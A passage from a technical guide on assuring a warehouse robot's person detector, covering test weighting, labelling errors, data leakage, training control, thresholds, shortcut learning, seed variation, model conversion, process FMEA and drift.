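A test set that follows the natural mix of encounters contains few of the cases that matter most. The technical report lists sampling by criticality as one remedy. The team can multiply how often each group of cases occurs by how severe a collision would be, and allocate the test pictures in proportion to the result.

Suppose that in normal operation 2% of the people in the robot's path are crouching, 5% are upright but half-hidden, and 93% are upright and in plain view. The HARA team gives collisions with these people severity scores of 10, 4 and 1 respectively. The products are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.93, so a test set of 10,000 images should contain about 1,500 crouching people, 1,500 half-hidden people and 7,000 in plain view. The developers test a retrained detector and get these results:

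| Group | Share in operation | Test images | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crouching | 0.02 | 1,500 | 30 | 2.0% |
| Upright, half-hidden | 0.05 | 1,500 | 45 | 3.0% |
| Upright, in plain view | 0.93 | 7,000 | 7 | 0.1% |

The detector missed 82 of 10,000 people, or 0.82%, but this is not its expected miss rate in operation, because the test set contains far too many difficult cases. The developers have to weight each group's result by its share in operation:

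p = Σ wₕ · pₕ

Here wₕ is the share of group h in operation and pₕ is the miss rate measured for that group. The estimate is 0.02 × 0.020 + 0.05 × 0.030 + 0.93 × 0.001 = 0.0028, or about 0.28%. The raw figure overstates the miss rate by a factor of almost three.

Oversampling mainly improves the estimates for the rare groups. With 4 misses among 200 crouching people, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 5%. With 30 misses among 1,500, the range shrinks to about 1.4% to 2.8%. For another site, such as the one with floor-level shelves, the developers only need to change the weights.

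This calculation assumes that the weights are right, so the developers need a random sample of real encounters to estimate them. It also assumes that the pictures in each group show people as they appear during operation. If volunteers crouch in bright light but workers usually crouch in the shadow of a shelf, no choice of weights will correct the 2%.

### Random and consistent labelling mistakes

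A short calculation shows why random labelling mistakes do less harm than consistent ones. Let η(x) be the probability that a person is present in picture x, and suppose that labellers flip each label by accident with probability ρ, whatever the picture shows. A picture then gets the label 1 with probability

η̃(x) = (1 − ρ) · η(x) + ρ · (1 − η(x)) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) · η(x)

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

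η̃(x) − ½ = (1 − 2ρ) · (η(x) − ½)

If ρ is below one half, 1 − 2ρ is positive and the two differences have the same sign. An ideal model that learned from the flipped labels would therefore make the same decision at a threshold of 0.5 as one that learned from correct labels.

This result doesn't hold for the person detector, which stops the robot at a threshold of 0.2. If 10% of the labels are flipped, the ideal score is 0.1 + 0.8 · η(x), which passes 0.2 when the true probability η(x) passes 0.125, so the robot makes more needless stops. If 20% are flipped, the ideal score is above 0.2 whenever there is any chance that somebody is present, and the robot would hardly move. The calculation also assumes an ideal model with unlimited data. A real model learns from a limited number of examples, and random labelling mistakes make some of them misleading.

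A consistent mistake has a different effect. If the labelling rule is to ignore anyone who is half-hidden, every picture of such a person gets a 0 unless it also shows somebody else. The ideal score for these pictures is then 0, and more data labelled under the same rule teaches the model more firmly to ignore half-hidden people. An unclear rule can do almost as much damage. If labellers leave out 90% of half-hidden people, the ideal score is 0.1 even where a person is certainly present, and the robot does not stop.

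The written labelling rule is therefore part of the safety specification. In an example from the AMLAS guidance, a car has to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, and labellers must record the point closest to the road for every pedestrian, including partly hidden ones. The warehouse rule might be "mark 1 if any part of a living person is visible, including legs under a pallet", with separate instructions for posters, mirrors and pictures too unclear for anyone to label.

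Developers who reuse a public data set also adopt its labelling rules. KITTI, a widely used set of street scenes, has separate classes for pedestrians, sitting people and cyclists. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) relabelled its pedestrians, counting someone as a pedestrian if annotators judged them to be a real human who was walking, running or standing. That definition may be sensible for pedestrians, but it would exclude a kneeling warehouse worker.

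### Measuring how many labels are wrong

Double annotation can reveal oversights. Two people label the same pictures without seeing each other's work, and a third settles the disagreements. Suppose one annotator finds 950 people, the other finds 940, and 900 people appear in both sets. Together they have found 990. If their oversights are independent, the estimated total is 950 × 940 / 900, or about 992, which leaves about two people whom neither found. The true total will be higher if both annotators tend to overlook the same people, such as dark figures behind racks.

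How annotators settle disagreements also matters. AMLAS guidance cites a study of retinal images in which a model's errors fell by 30% in relative terms when its developers replaced a majority vote of three specialists with labels that the same specialists agreed on through adjudication.

Even well-known data sets have many missing labels. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled images from four of them. COCO and Pascal VOC show everyday scenes, while KITTI and Cityscapes show streets. Annotators marked every object they could find, and at least eleven people then judged what each one was. To check the result, experts reviewed 600 images from each set (500 for Cityscapes) and looked for anything still missing:

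| Data set | Visible objects missing from the original labels | Still missing after relabelling | Large, clear objects missing, as a share of the original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% | 2.4% |
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% | 2.4% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% | 3.6% |

The 41.5% figure for KITTI overstates how many objects its labellers missed by mistake, because it includes objects in regions they had deliberately marked as "don't care". Most of the missing objects in the four sets were small, partly hidden or crowded together. The last column counts only objects at least 40 pixels high that annotators identified with a probability of 80% or more. It is the better guide for the robot, since a person close enough to be in danger fills much of the picture. Even so, a few per cent of missing labels would be a serious problem in a test set meant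 to support a claim of a miss rate below 1%.

Relabelling changed the detectors' scores but left their ranking largely the same. Labels can therefore be good enough for choosing the best of several models but too poor for a safety claim, which depends on the absolute error rate.

Careful labelling takes a lot of work. In a 2025 study of KITTI by Penquitt and colleagues, drawing each box by their most thorough method took about 104 seconds of work, and checking what it contained took another 125. At that rate, 10,000 boxes would take more than 600 hours. The study found that at least 18% of the original pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. It also tested automatic methods that compare the labels with a trained detector's output and flag suspicious differences. These found hundreds of errors with little human effort, but even the best missed up to 66%. One reason to expect missed errors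 is that there is no difference to flag when both the labellers and the detector overlook a person.

An audit therefore has to include a random sample of whole images, checked by people who cannot see the existing labels, because annotators tend to accept a suggested answer when they are unsure. The 2026 study measured this effect in some of its data. If auditors find no mistakes among 300 randomly chosen labels of half-hidden people, the developers can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such labels are wrong. The auditors also need to compare the labelling rule with the HARA. If the rule excludes half-hidden people and the auditors only check whether the labels follow it, they will approve a set in which every half-hidden person is missing.

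### Keeping the test data separate

The robot's camera might store ten images a second, so a worker who is in view for four seconds appears in 40 nearly identical pictures. If the developers randomly assign 80% of all the pictures to the training set, each picture of this worker in the test set will have about 31 near-copies in the training set. The detector can then do well in the test by memorising this worker. This is data leakage, in which information from the test data affects the training or the choice of model and makes the test results too good.

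*Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) compares random splits with splits that keep related images together. It scores detectors by mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 of how well they find and locate objects. On photographs of wheat, a detector scored 80.0 on a randomly chosen validation set but only 61.5 on a separate test set. When related images were kept together, the scores were 70.0 and 62.5. The gap shrank from 18.5 points to 7.5, mostly because the validation score fell. The new split hardly improved the detector, but it made the validation score a more realistic estimate of performance. On drone photographs, random splitting gave a validation score of 38.0 and a test score of 29.1. Leakage of related images between the training and validation sets may not explain all of these gaps, since a separate test set may also be harder.

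To prevent leakage, developers assign whole groups of pictures to one set. They have several ways to form the groups:

| Split by | What it prevents | What the sets may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Encounter | Neighbouring video frames in both sets | The same worker, clothes and aisle a minute later |
| Day | The same temporary stacks and weather in both sets | The same staff, shelves and lamps |
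| Person | The same worker in both sets | The same shelves, floor and lamps |
| Site | The same building and, usually, the same staff | The same make of camera and labelling rule |

Splitting by time alone can leave much of the leakage between training and test data. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) tested a network that separates the colour of surfaces from the lighting in a scene. The network scored 17.65 decibels (higher is better) with a random split, 17.28 when tested on later frames from the same scenes, and 16.16 on new scenes. The split by time removed only about a quarter of the inflation in the random-split score, because figures, materials and lighting persisted throughout each scene.

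The right split depends on what the developers want to claim. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) finds that 41 of the 128 time-series data sets in a public archive had test sets that were not independent of the training sets. In 17, identical series appeared in both sets. In the other 24, the two sets shared sources, such as recordings of the same subject. The paper distinguishes between recognising a class in new subjects, which requires a split by subject, and recognising a known subject again, which requires new recordings of that subject. Developers who want to sell the robot to new customers need to split by site. If it will only work in one warehouse, they can test it there on new days, but they should still split by person because staff change.

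Leakage does not always affect the result measurably. *Fields of The World* (2024), a set of satellite images of farmland, has test images that border on training images. Its developers compared these with isolated test images and found no statistically significant difference in performance for any country. But a group split takes little extra work if developers plan it before collecting the data.

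Developers can also test a split for hidden leakage. In *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024), researchers moved test images in steps into the training set of an object detector. Two detection scores rose by more than 12% at each of the first two steps when the split was clean, but never by more than 5% when it already leaked. In a split with no exact duplicates, the rise stayed below about 2%, which the researchers took as evidence of leakage. A small rise could also mean that the detector was already close to its best possible score, so the method is better for flagging possible leakage than for confirming it.

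Splitting data by group can make the classes more unbalanced. *Local Lesion Generation is Effective for Capsule Endoscopy Image Data Augmentation* (2024) reports that this happened when all the frames of each medical video were kept together, because some conditions appeared in only a few videos. In the warehouse, most of the examples of crouching people might come from the site with floor-level shelves. Putting that site in the test set leaves the detector few examples to learn from, while putting it in the training set leaves few for the test. The developers then have to collect more examples of crouching people at other sites.

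Related pictures also reduce the strength of the evidence within a single set. With m pictures per encounter and a correlation of r between their results, n pictures are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

independent ones. If the developers test on 300 encounters with 40 pictures each and r is 0.9, the 12,000 pictures are worth only about 330. The claim that the detector misses fewer than 1% of crouching people therefore needs 300 separate encounters without a miss, and 300 frames from a few encounters would not be enough. For a claim about new sites, even 300 encounters at one site say little, because they sample only one building.

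Edited and simulated pictures also belong to groups, so if developers brighten or rotate a training photograph, every altered copy has to stay in the training set.

### Repairing weak groups

In *GH-ESD* (2025), researchers found that a detector did badly on one group of images, those of bicycles partly hidden by a person. To try to correct this, they searched the COCO training images for similar cases and gave these more weight during further training. For comparison, they trained another copy of the detector on all the bicycle images without the extra weight. In separate image classification tests, their approach did as well as or better than earlier methods of finding weak groups, measured by accuracy on the worst group.

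Other researchers have worked on finding the groups automatically. *AIA²* (2026) clusters pictures by both their content and the model's predictions, so that each cluster contains similar pictures with similar, often wrong, predictions. *CB-SLICE* (2026) clusters only the errors. It recovered known groups more accurately than competing methods and also found previously unknown ones. However, it requires a model that first predicts named concepts, which an ordinary person detector does not do.

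These experiments suggest that developers can reduce a subgroup's errors once they have found the subgroup. They are much weaker evidence that curation removes subgroup failures altogether. *Vision* (2026), a paper proposing data-centred methods, describes curation as "fundamentally limited by observability", because misleading patterns that nobody can detect stay in the data. It measures the problem by the difference in loss between the worst and best groups. This difference can mislead as a target, since it also shrinks if the model gets worse at its best group. Developers should therefore track each group's miss rate separately.

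After a repair, the developers also need new test pictures. They used the 40 crouching people missed in the first test to decide what to fix, and they may have added some of those pictures to the new training set. A good result on the same pictures would show only that the detector now detects those 40 people.

### Releasing the data

Before training the release version, the developers freeze the data sets and give them version numbers. AMLAS guidance calls for a data generation log that explains decisions about collecting, processing and adding to the data. For each picture, the warehouse team might record the site, date, robot, camera, volunteer or encounter number, labeller and version of the labelling rule. It can also store a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, to detect any later change to the picture.

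These records let the team trace and repair errors. If it discovers that one labeller ignored half-hidden people throughout March, it can find the affected pictures, correct them and identify every model trained on them. Under accuracy, the University of York guidance also covers the software that collects and prepares the data. For example, a program that crops the bottom of each picture could remove kneeling workers but leave the labels unchanged.

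Gauerhof's doctoral thesis, *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, proposes explicit links between the documents and data produced at each stage of development, to compensate for being unable to trace a requirement to lines of code. In the warehouse, the links would connect the hazard "robot hits kneeling worker" to the data requirement, the pictures that meet it, the version of the detector trained on them and the test results. If any of these changed, a reviewer could see which results no longer apply.

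AMLAS uses three data sets. The developers train and tune the model on the first, which includes the validation set, and test candidate models on the second. A separate team collects the third, called verification data, and tries to make the model fail in realistic ways. The developers learn nothing about the verification data in advance, because they could otherwise train a model to pass on those particular images without handling the wider class of failures. Once the developers have seen the results, the verification data are somewhat less useful for testing later versions.

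The verification team oversamples difficult combinations, such as a crouching person in dark clothes on a wet floor. The raw miss rate from its tests therefore needs to be weighted, as with any oversampled test, before it can describe normal operation.

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition suggests basing the independence of the test team on the levels in IEC 61508. But independence does not help if the testers and developers use the same faulty labelling rule. The testers should therefore write their own rule from the HARA and compare it with the developers' before anyone labels the verification data.

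## Controlling the training process

Once the data sets are frozen, the robot's developers will probably train dozens of versions of the person detector, changing the size of the network or the weight given to each kind of mistake, and keep the version that looks best. Each choice can introduce a systematic error, and a few weeks later nobody may remember the reason for the choice. Controlling the process means making what choices they can before training, recording the rest, and checking for faults that a good average score can hide.

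### Four faults in the training procedure

ISO 26262 is the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508, and its part 6 covers software. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) examined which of that part's requirements still work for a trained model. Weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it, they found that about half of the verification and testing methods no longer apply without a complete specification. If people can't interpret the model, about three quarters of the verification methods no longer apply, but testing is hardly affected. The person detector lacks a complete specification, and people can't interpret its model.

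To fill part of the gap, they propose additional requirements, which are suggestions and not part of the standard. One calls for an analysis of the training procedure that addresses four faults:

| Fault | Example in the warehouse | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Training and operating environments differ | The camera that took the training pictures was 20 centimetres higher than the robot's | Record the camera's position and settings, and test on the robot itself |
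| Nobody plans for distribution shift | Staff change to padded coats in winter | Collect data in every season and plan for retraining after release |
| The loss does not represent safety | A missed person counts the same as a needless stop | Weight the loss or lower the threshold |
| Too little regularisation | The detector memorises the aisles in the training pictures | Penalise complexity and vary the pictures |

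Another proposal requires developers to assess, before training, whether they need machine learning, and to use ordinary programming if it would do the job acceptably. Salay and Czarnecki contrast "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", which nobody can specify completely, with "detect obstacles within 10 metres", which a programmer can implement with suitable sensors. If the warehouse robot can stop for every obstacle and still work acceptably, the developers should not train a person detector. They need one only if pallets stick out into the aisles so often that the robot would hardly move.

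A third proposal is to build partial specifications into the training. A partial specification does not define a person, but it states something that must hold for every picture. An invariant, for example, is a change g to the picture I that must not alter the model's answer F:

F(g(I)) = F(I)

A picture of a person still shows a person after a transformation g shifts everything in it one pixel to the right, so the network's classification should not change. Developers can add a term to the loss that penalises violations of this invariant, or choose a type of network that satisfies it by design.

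### A plan and a repeatable run

A written training plan names the data version, the candidate architectures, the range of each setting, the number of runs, the rule for choosing among them and the person who approves exceptions. It also sets the acceptance criteria, such as that the detector must miss fewer than 1% of crouching people, with 95% confidence, after it has been converted to run on the robot's computer. The team has to set this figure in advance, because people who have just measured 1.4% can easily convince themselves that 1.5% was acceptable all along. Salay and Czarnecki read ISO 26262 as making every failure on the test set serious enough to need its own assessment, even if the detector meets the criterion.

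For each run, the developers record the exact data, code, library versions, settings and random seed. The seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the pictures. If all of these stay the same, the program should produce the same model, although two runs can still produce different models if the processor adds numbers in a different order.

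These records help the team find the cause of an error. Suppose version 14 misses people in rain gear and version 13 did not. If the team changed the data, the seed and a library between the two versions, any of the three could be the cause. With complete records, the team can go back and change one at a time. Before release, a second person should repeat the final run using only the records, which often reveals a setting that was on someone's computer but not in the records. These steps make a run repeatable, but the model it produces can still be bad.

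The training software can introduce errors too. IEC 61508 classifies development tools by the harm they can do. The strictest class covers tools whose output becomes part of the safety-related software or its data, which includes a training library because it produces the parameters. A program that calculates miss rates is in a lower class because it can hide an error in the detector but can't introduce one. Salay and Czarnecki expect developers to verify their tools against documented requirements and, ideally, to qualify them formally. That is difficult for the uncertified commercial libraries most teams use. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of the standard also mentions confidence gained from use. The obvious faults in a library with a million users have probably been fixed, but wide use is weaker evidence that an unusual combination of options works correctly. Developers can check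 the evaluation program by giving it 100 pictures with seven planted misses and seeing whether it reports seven.

### Architecture, regularisation and augmentation

Salay and Czarnecki recommend that developers choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, and that the safety case justify any less interpretable choice. For camera images, this will usually still mean using a neural network, but a reviewer can ask why the network needs 50 million parameters when a version with five million performs as well on every group of people.

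Regularisation discourages a model from fitting the quirks of its training pictures. A common method adds a penalty for large parameters to the average loss:

L(θ) + λ · Σ θⱼ²

The setting λ determines the strength of the penalty. The model overfits if λ is too low, but if λ is too high, it may learn a simple rule that works for people standing upright and misses the few who kneel. Developers therefore need to monitor each group's miss rate while they adjust λ. Another method, dropout, switches off random parts of the network during training. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, this keeps the network from relying on a single node for a particular feature.

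In augmentation, the developers add altered copies of the pictures, for example shifted, rotated or darkened ones. Every alteration assumes that the label stays correct. A shift of a few pixels is harmless, but a larger one can push a person at the edge out of the picture and leave a label of 1 on an empty aisle. Adversarial training goes further and looks for the alteration δ, within a fixed limit, that raises the loss most:

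minimise over θ: Σ max ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ)

For each picture, the program finds the δ that increases the loss most, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered picture. The detector becomes less sensitive to alterations of that kind and size, but it may be no better at handling a posture that was absent from its training data.

### Weighing a missed person against a needless stop

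Suppose the HARA team decides that missing a person costs 99 times as much as a needless stop. Let p be the probability that somebody is in the robot's path. If the robot drives on, the expected cost is 99p. If it stops, the expected cost is 1 − p. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

99p > 1 − p, or p > 0.01

If the model's probabilities are accurate, the detector should signal a person at a score of 0.01 or higher. In general, if a missed person is r times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold should be 1/(1 + r). The threshold used so far is 0.2, so the developers who chose it were treating a missed person as only four times as bad, perhaps without realising it.

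With a threshold of 0.01, the robot would stop for the kneeling workers whom the model scored at 0.05. But their scores were still wrong, because every one of their pictures showed a person. Another group might score 0.005 and remain undetected. The developers therefore have to check the accuracy of low scores for each group as well as overall. If the scores are accurate, about 100 of every 10,000 pictures with scores near 0.01 should contain people. A lower threshold also requires more accurate labels. At a threshold of 0.2, randomly flipping 20% of the labels brought the robot almost to a standstill, but at 0.01, flipping 1% is enough.

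The developers can instead put the cost into the loss by multiplying the loss on every picture of a person by 99. The ideal score then becomes

s = 99p / (99p + 1 − p)

which is 0.5 when p is 0.01. For an ideal model, a weight of 99 with a threshold of 0.5 gives the same decisions as no weight with a threshold of 0.01. A team that uses both the weight and the low threshold counts the cost twice, and its robot stops whenever p exceeds about 1 in 9,800. Balancing the data has a similar effect. If one picture in 100 from ordinary driving shows a person, and the developers raise that share to half, they have already applied a weight of 99.

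A real network has limited capacity and data, so the weights given to training examples also influence what it learns. The 80 kneeling workers added only 0.003 to the average loss. With a weight of 100, they would add 0.3 and have more influence on training. However, the developers can only increase the weight of a group they have identified.

A lower threshold reduces availability, the share of time the robot can work. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 hours of driving, with 10,000 people in the robot's path and 30 seconds lost at each needless stop. The last column is the number of needless stops plus 99 times the number of missed people.

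| Threshold | Missed people | Needless stops | Time lost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.8% | 5,950 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 2,200 | 1.8% | 3,190 |
| 0.001 | 4 | 5,200 | 4.3% | 5,596 |

The threshold of 0.01 has the lowest total cost, but ten missed people in 1,000 hours is far too many for a SIL 2 function. A cost ratio lets the developers trade injuries against delays, but the HARA limits dangerous failures regardless of how much time is saved. The developers should use the ratio only to choose among thresholds that meet this limit. If none does, they need a better detector or another protective device. Needless stops can also become a safety problem, because staff who lose patience with them may switch the detector off.

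### Shortcuts that pass the tests

A shortcut is a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) demonstrates one with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers removed the link between shape and position, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions. Nothing in the training data indicated that shape mattered rather than position. The researchers add that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture, could not have taken this shortcut, so reviewing the architecture can sometimes prevent a shortcut.

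They also describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

Some shortcuts are invisible to people. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and image compression leave in pixels. They recompressed the ImageNet training pictures with 22 different JPEG settings and controlled how closely the setting depended on the object shown. When the dependence was strong, the trained networks did worse on the original test pictures but better on test pictures recompressed by the same rule as the training pictures. A team that tested only on the recompressed pictures would have concluded that its model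 was improving.

This could easily happen in the warehouse. If the developers stage most of their crouching pictures in one session and save them at a different compression setting from the other pictures, the detector may learn to recognise the compression instead of the posture. Test pictures from another staged session, saved at the same setting, would not reveal the fault.

Augmentation can help. Stojnić and colleagues found that blurring the training pictures made networks less sensitive to processing traces but had little effect on camera traces. Adding random colour changes and conversion to grey greatly reduced sensitivity to both. Other countermeasures need information that developers may not have. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) notes that training on the worst group's loss instead of the average requires labels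 showing which pictures each shortcut affects, and that shortcut learning has received little attention in robotics.

Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers check whether every feature the model uses is causally related to its answer, and whether each test passed or failed for the intended reason. In practice, developers often do this with a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that influenced a score. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) warns that such maps can fail basic sanity checks or change under small perturbations, and that a model may rely on features people cannot notice. Even a perfect map would do little to reveal compression traces, because they are spread over the whole picture.

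A more reliable check is to change only the suspected feature. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a coloured square to some of the training pictures of dogs. As the share of dogs with the square rose, the model did worse on dogs without it and on ships with it. The warehouse team can compare scores for the same worker photographed with and without a yellow vest, or for one picture saved at several compression settings, but this only tests features that somebody already suspects.

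### Runs that differ only by chance

A very small model shows how underspecification arises, so that runs with equal test results have different weaknesses. Let its score be

a · h + b · v

where h is 1 if the picture contains a human shape, v is 1 if it contains a yellow vest, and both are otherwise 0. If everyone in the data wears a vest and no vest appears without a person, h and v are always equal. Every pair of parameters with a + b = 1 then gives perfect scores. Training changes a and b by equal amounts, so the random difference between their starting values never disappears. A run that starts at a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 ends at 0.6 and 0.4. Another starts at −0.2 and 0.8 and ends at 0 and 1.

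Both models pass every test. When a visitor without a vest steps in front of the robot, the first gives a score of 0.6 and the second gives 0, and changing the threshold can't fix the second. A weak penalty on large parameters would bring both runs close to a = b = 0.5. This would remove the role of chance, but the values would come from the penalty, not from evidence about vests. Adding pictures of people without vests would determine the correct values, because only a = 1 and b = 0 fits both those pictures and the existing data.

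D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which relying on a misleading feature gives the best score on the training distribution. For example, one skin-lesion model relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Two identically trained models should share a structural defect, so retraining would not reveal it. Underspecified runs differ from each other, so D'Amour and colleagues detect the problem by training the same model with different seeds and comparing the results on stress tests. They found evidence of underspecification in all the applications they studied, from medical imaging to language processing.

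*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports on six training runs of a speech-recognition model that started from the same parameters and differed only in their seeds, which affected the order of the data and the dropout. On held-out recordings from a familiar source, the runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On a different collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run that had done best on the familiar source did worst. The gap may be a different size for a warehouse camera, but the experiment is a clear warning against choosing a run by its ordinary test score.

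D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test, and the warehouse team can use all of them. It can compare miss rates between groups such as crouching and standing people, measure performance at a new site, and make controlled changes to individual pictures. If five training runs produce detectors that miss between 1% and 12% of the people at the new site, the training data probably do not determine how the detector should behave there. Collecting pictures that do determine this is better than choosing the detector that misses 1%, because the next retraining might produce one that misses 12%.

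### Choosing the best of many runs

The developers may claim a miss rate below 1% for crouching people, with 95% confidence, if the detector finds all 300 in a test. A version that really misses 1% has about a 5% chance of passing (0.99³⁰⁰). Now suppose they train 20 such versions, test them all and release one that passes. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.049)²⁰ ≈ 0.63

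Almost none of the claimed 95% confidence remains, although each test was correct. Versions tested on the same pictures tend to miss the same people, which lowers the figure somewhat, but nobody knows in advance by how much.

The cleanest remedy is to choose one version with the validation set and test only that one on the untouched data. If the team has to test 20 versions, it can divide the permitted 5% by 20. Each version must then detect about 600 crouching people without a miss, instead of 300. This correction holds even when the versions' results are related, but only if the team fixed all 20 versions before seeing any test results. If the test results of version 7 influenced the design of version 8, the team needs new test data.

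Chance can also mislead a team that is comparing designs. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), more training data appeared to reduce the error score from 0.049 to 0.035 in one series of runs, but the average over three new seeds stayed at about 0.040 at every data size. Two of the new runs had the same score on 1,000 test items but disagreed on 17 of them. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that one model outperforms another. A training plan should therefore specify several runs of each design, and a developer who reports only the best run should at least say how many there were.

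### Testing the converted model

Before the detector that passed these tests can control the brakes, the developers have to convert it for the robot's small computer, which changes it slightly. Quantisation, for example, can move a score across the threshold. If the output has 256 levels between 0 and 1, the available scores nearest the threshold of 0.01 are 0.0078 and 0.0118. If the converted model always rounds down, a person who scored 0.0105 before conversion now scores 0.0078, and the robot no longer stops. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition also lists pruning and knowledge distillation. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, including its wrong outputs for crouching people.

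The same document describes pruning as a defence against manipulated training data. Developers run clean pictures through the network and remove the nodes that rarely respond, because an attacker may have hidden unwanted behaviour in them. The clean pictures need to include plenty of rare cases, such as kneeling workers, or the developers may also remove the nodes that respond to those cases.

After conversion, the developers run the same pictures through both versions and compare the results picture by picture. Conversion creates the pair needed for a back-to-back test, although Salay and Czarnecki class such comparison of a model with its code as not applicable to machine learning. The average alone can mislead, because if the original missed ten people and the converted version misses eleven, the converted version may have found five of those ten and missed six people the original detected,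 perhaps all of them crouching.

The comparison should take place on the robot's own computer, with pictures from its own camera. ISO 26262 requires the test environment to match the target as closely as possible, and Salay and Czarnecki expect trained models to be even more sensitive to differences between the two than ordinary software. Any later change to the converter or the processor is a reason to repeat the comparison.

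### A process FMEA for the person detector

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is an established way of listing what can go wrong, why, and with what result. A process FMEA applies this to the steps of making a product, which here means training a model. Clause 11.5.3 of the technical report reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards suggests using it to find and eliminate sources of bias and limitation in offline training, but gives no worked example. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, provides a template with eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from use, and lists typical failures and countermeasures for each.

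A short version for the warehouse might look like this:

| Step | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Detector can recognise staged pictures by their compression | It misses crouching workers in real use | Staged pictures have their own file setting | Use the robot's camera and settings; test recompressed copies |
| Set loss and threshold | Cost of a miss counts twice | Robot stops constantly and staff switch it off | Balanced data combined with a low threshold | Independent review; check scores on the natural mix of pictures |
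| Train | Detector relies on vests | Robot hits a visitor | Everyone in the data wears a vest | Add people without vests; compare several seeds |
| Select | A lucky run wins | True miss rate is above the claim | Many versions tested on the same pictures | Select on the validation set; test once |
| Convert | Low scores fall below the threshold | Robot misses people whom the original detected | Rounding | Compare both versions picture by picture |
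| Install | Robot receives the wrong parameter file | An untested version controls the brakes | Manual copying | Check the file's hash at start-up |

The team rates each row for severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10. Multiplying the three ratings gives a risk priority number. For the conversion row, ratings of 9, 4 and 7 give 252. If a picture-by-picture comparison reduces the detection rating to 2, the number falls to 72. The severity rating stays at 9 because the comparison doesn't change how much harm a collision would cause.

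Ranking rows by the product of their ratings can put them in the wrong order. A failure rated 10, 2 and 2 scores 40, while one rated 2, 5 and 5 scores 50, even though the first might kill somebody and the second might only delay a delivery. The team should therefore examine every row with a high severity rating, whatever its score.

A template's usefulness also depends on its entries. For incorrect scaling of the data, Schmitt and colleagues suggest automated feature engineering, which would not necessarily reveal a scaling mistake. Their descriptions of the training and deployment steps do not mention random seeds or quantisation, so a team that treated the list as complete could overlook both. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a related analysis that also includes the observable signals of each failure. A column for these signals would improve the template, since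 a control such as "monitor the training" is of little use until somebody decides what to look for.

Schmitt and colleagues left demonstrating the method's benefits to future work. The follow-up paper, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), adds a first step for defining the problem and analysing system hazards, and another for producing the labels. It also replaces the usual rating criteria with ones written for machine learning, because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous. The abstract describes the method as proven and mentions applications to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots, but reports no comparison of error rates with and without the method.

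*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) is more critical of such adaptations in general, arguing that AI researchers have borrowed FMEA and similar techniques without the knowledge of context that safety engineers take for granted, including where in a system's life cycle each technique belongs. For the warehouse, this is a good reason to involve the people who wrote the HARA in filling in the table. A data scientist may know that rounding down can change a score from 0.0105 to 0.0078 but need the HARA team to identify which people the robot could then hit.

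## Keeping the deployed model within its tested conditions

The person detector's test results apply to the camera, sites and people in the tests. After release, all of these can change while the model's parameters stay the same. A technician may mount a replacement camera at a slightly different angle, the staff may get new rain gear, a customer may put the robot in a second warehouse, and an ageing image sensor may produce noisier pictures. Any of these changes can make the detector repeatedly miss a certain kind of person, even if it detected such people reliably before.

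### Data drift and concept drift

The technical report in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition describes two kinds of drift. In data drift, the inputs in operation move away from the training inputs and performance suffers. The causes it lists include seasonal changes, unforeseen input from operators and a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the correct output changes. In the report's example, which is much like the earlier case of the faster robot, somebody speeds up a machine, and the distance that a model allows between it and an operator is no longer safe. The report also states that the inputs change when concept drift occurs, which contradicts its example, where the inputs stay the same.

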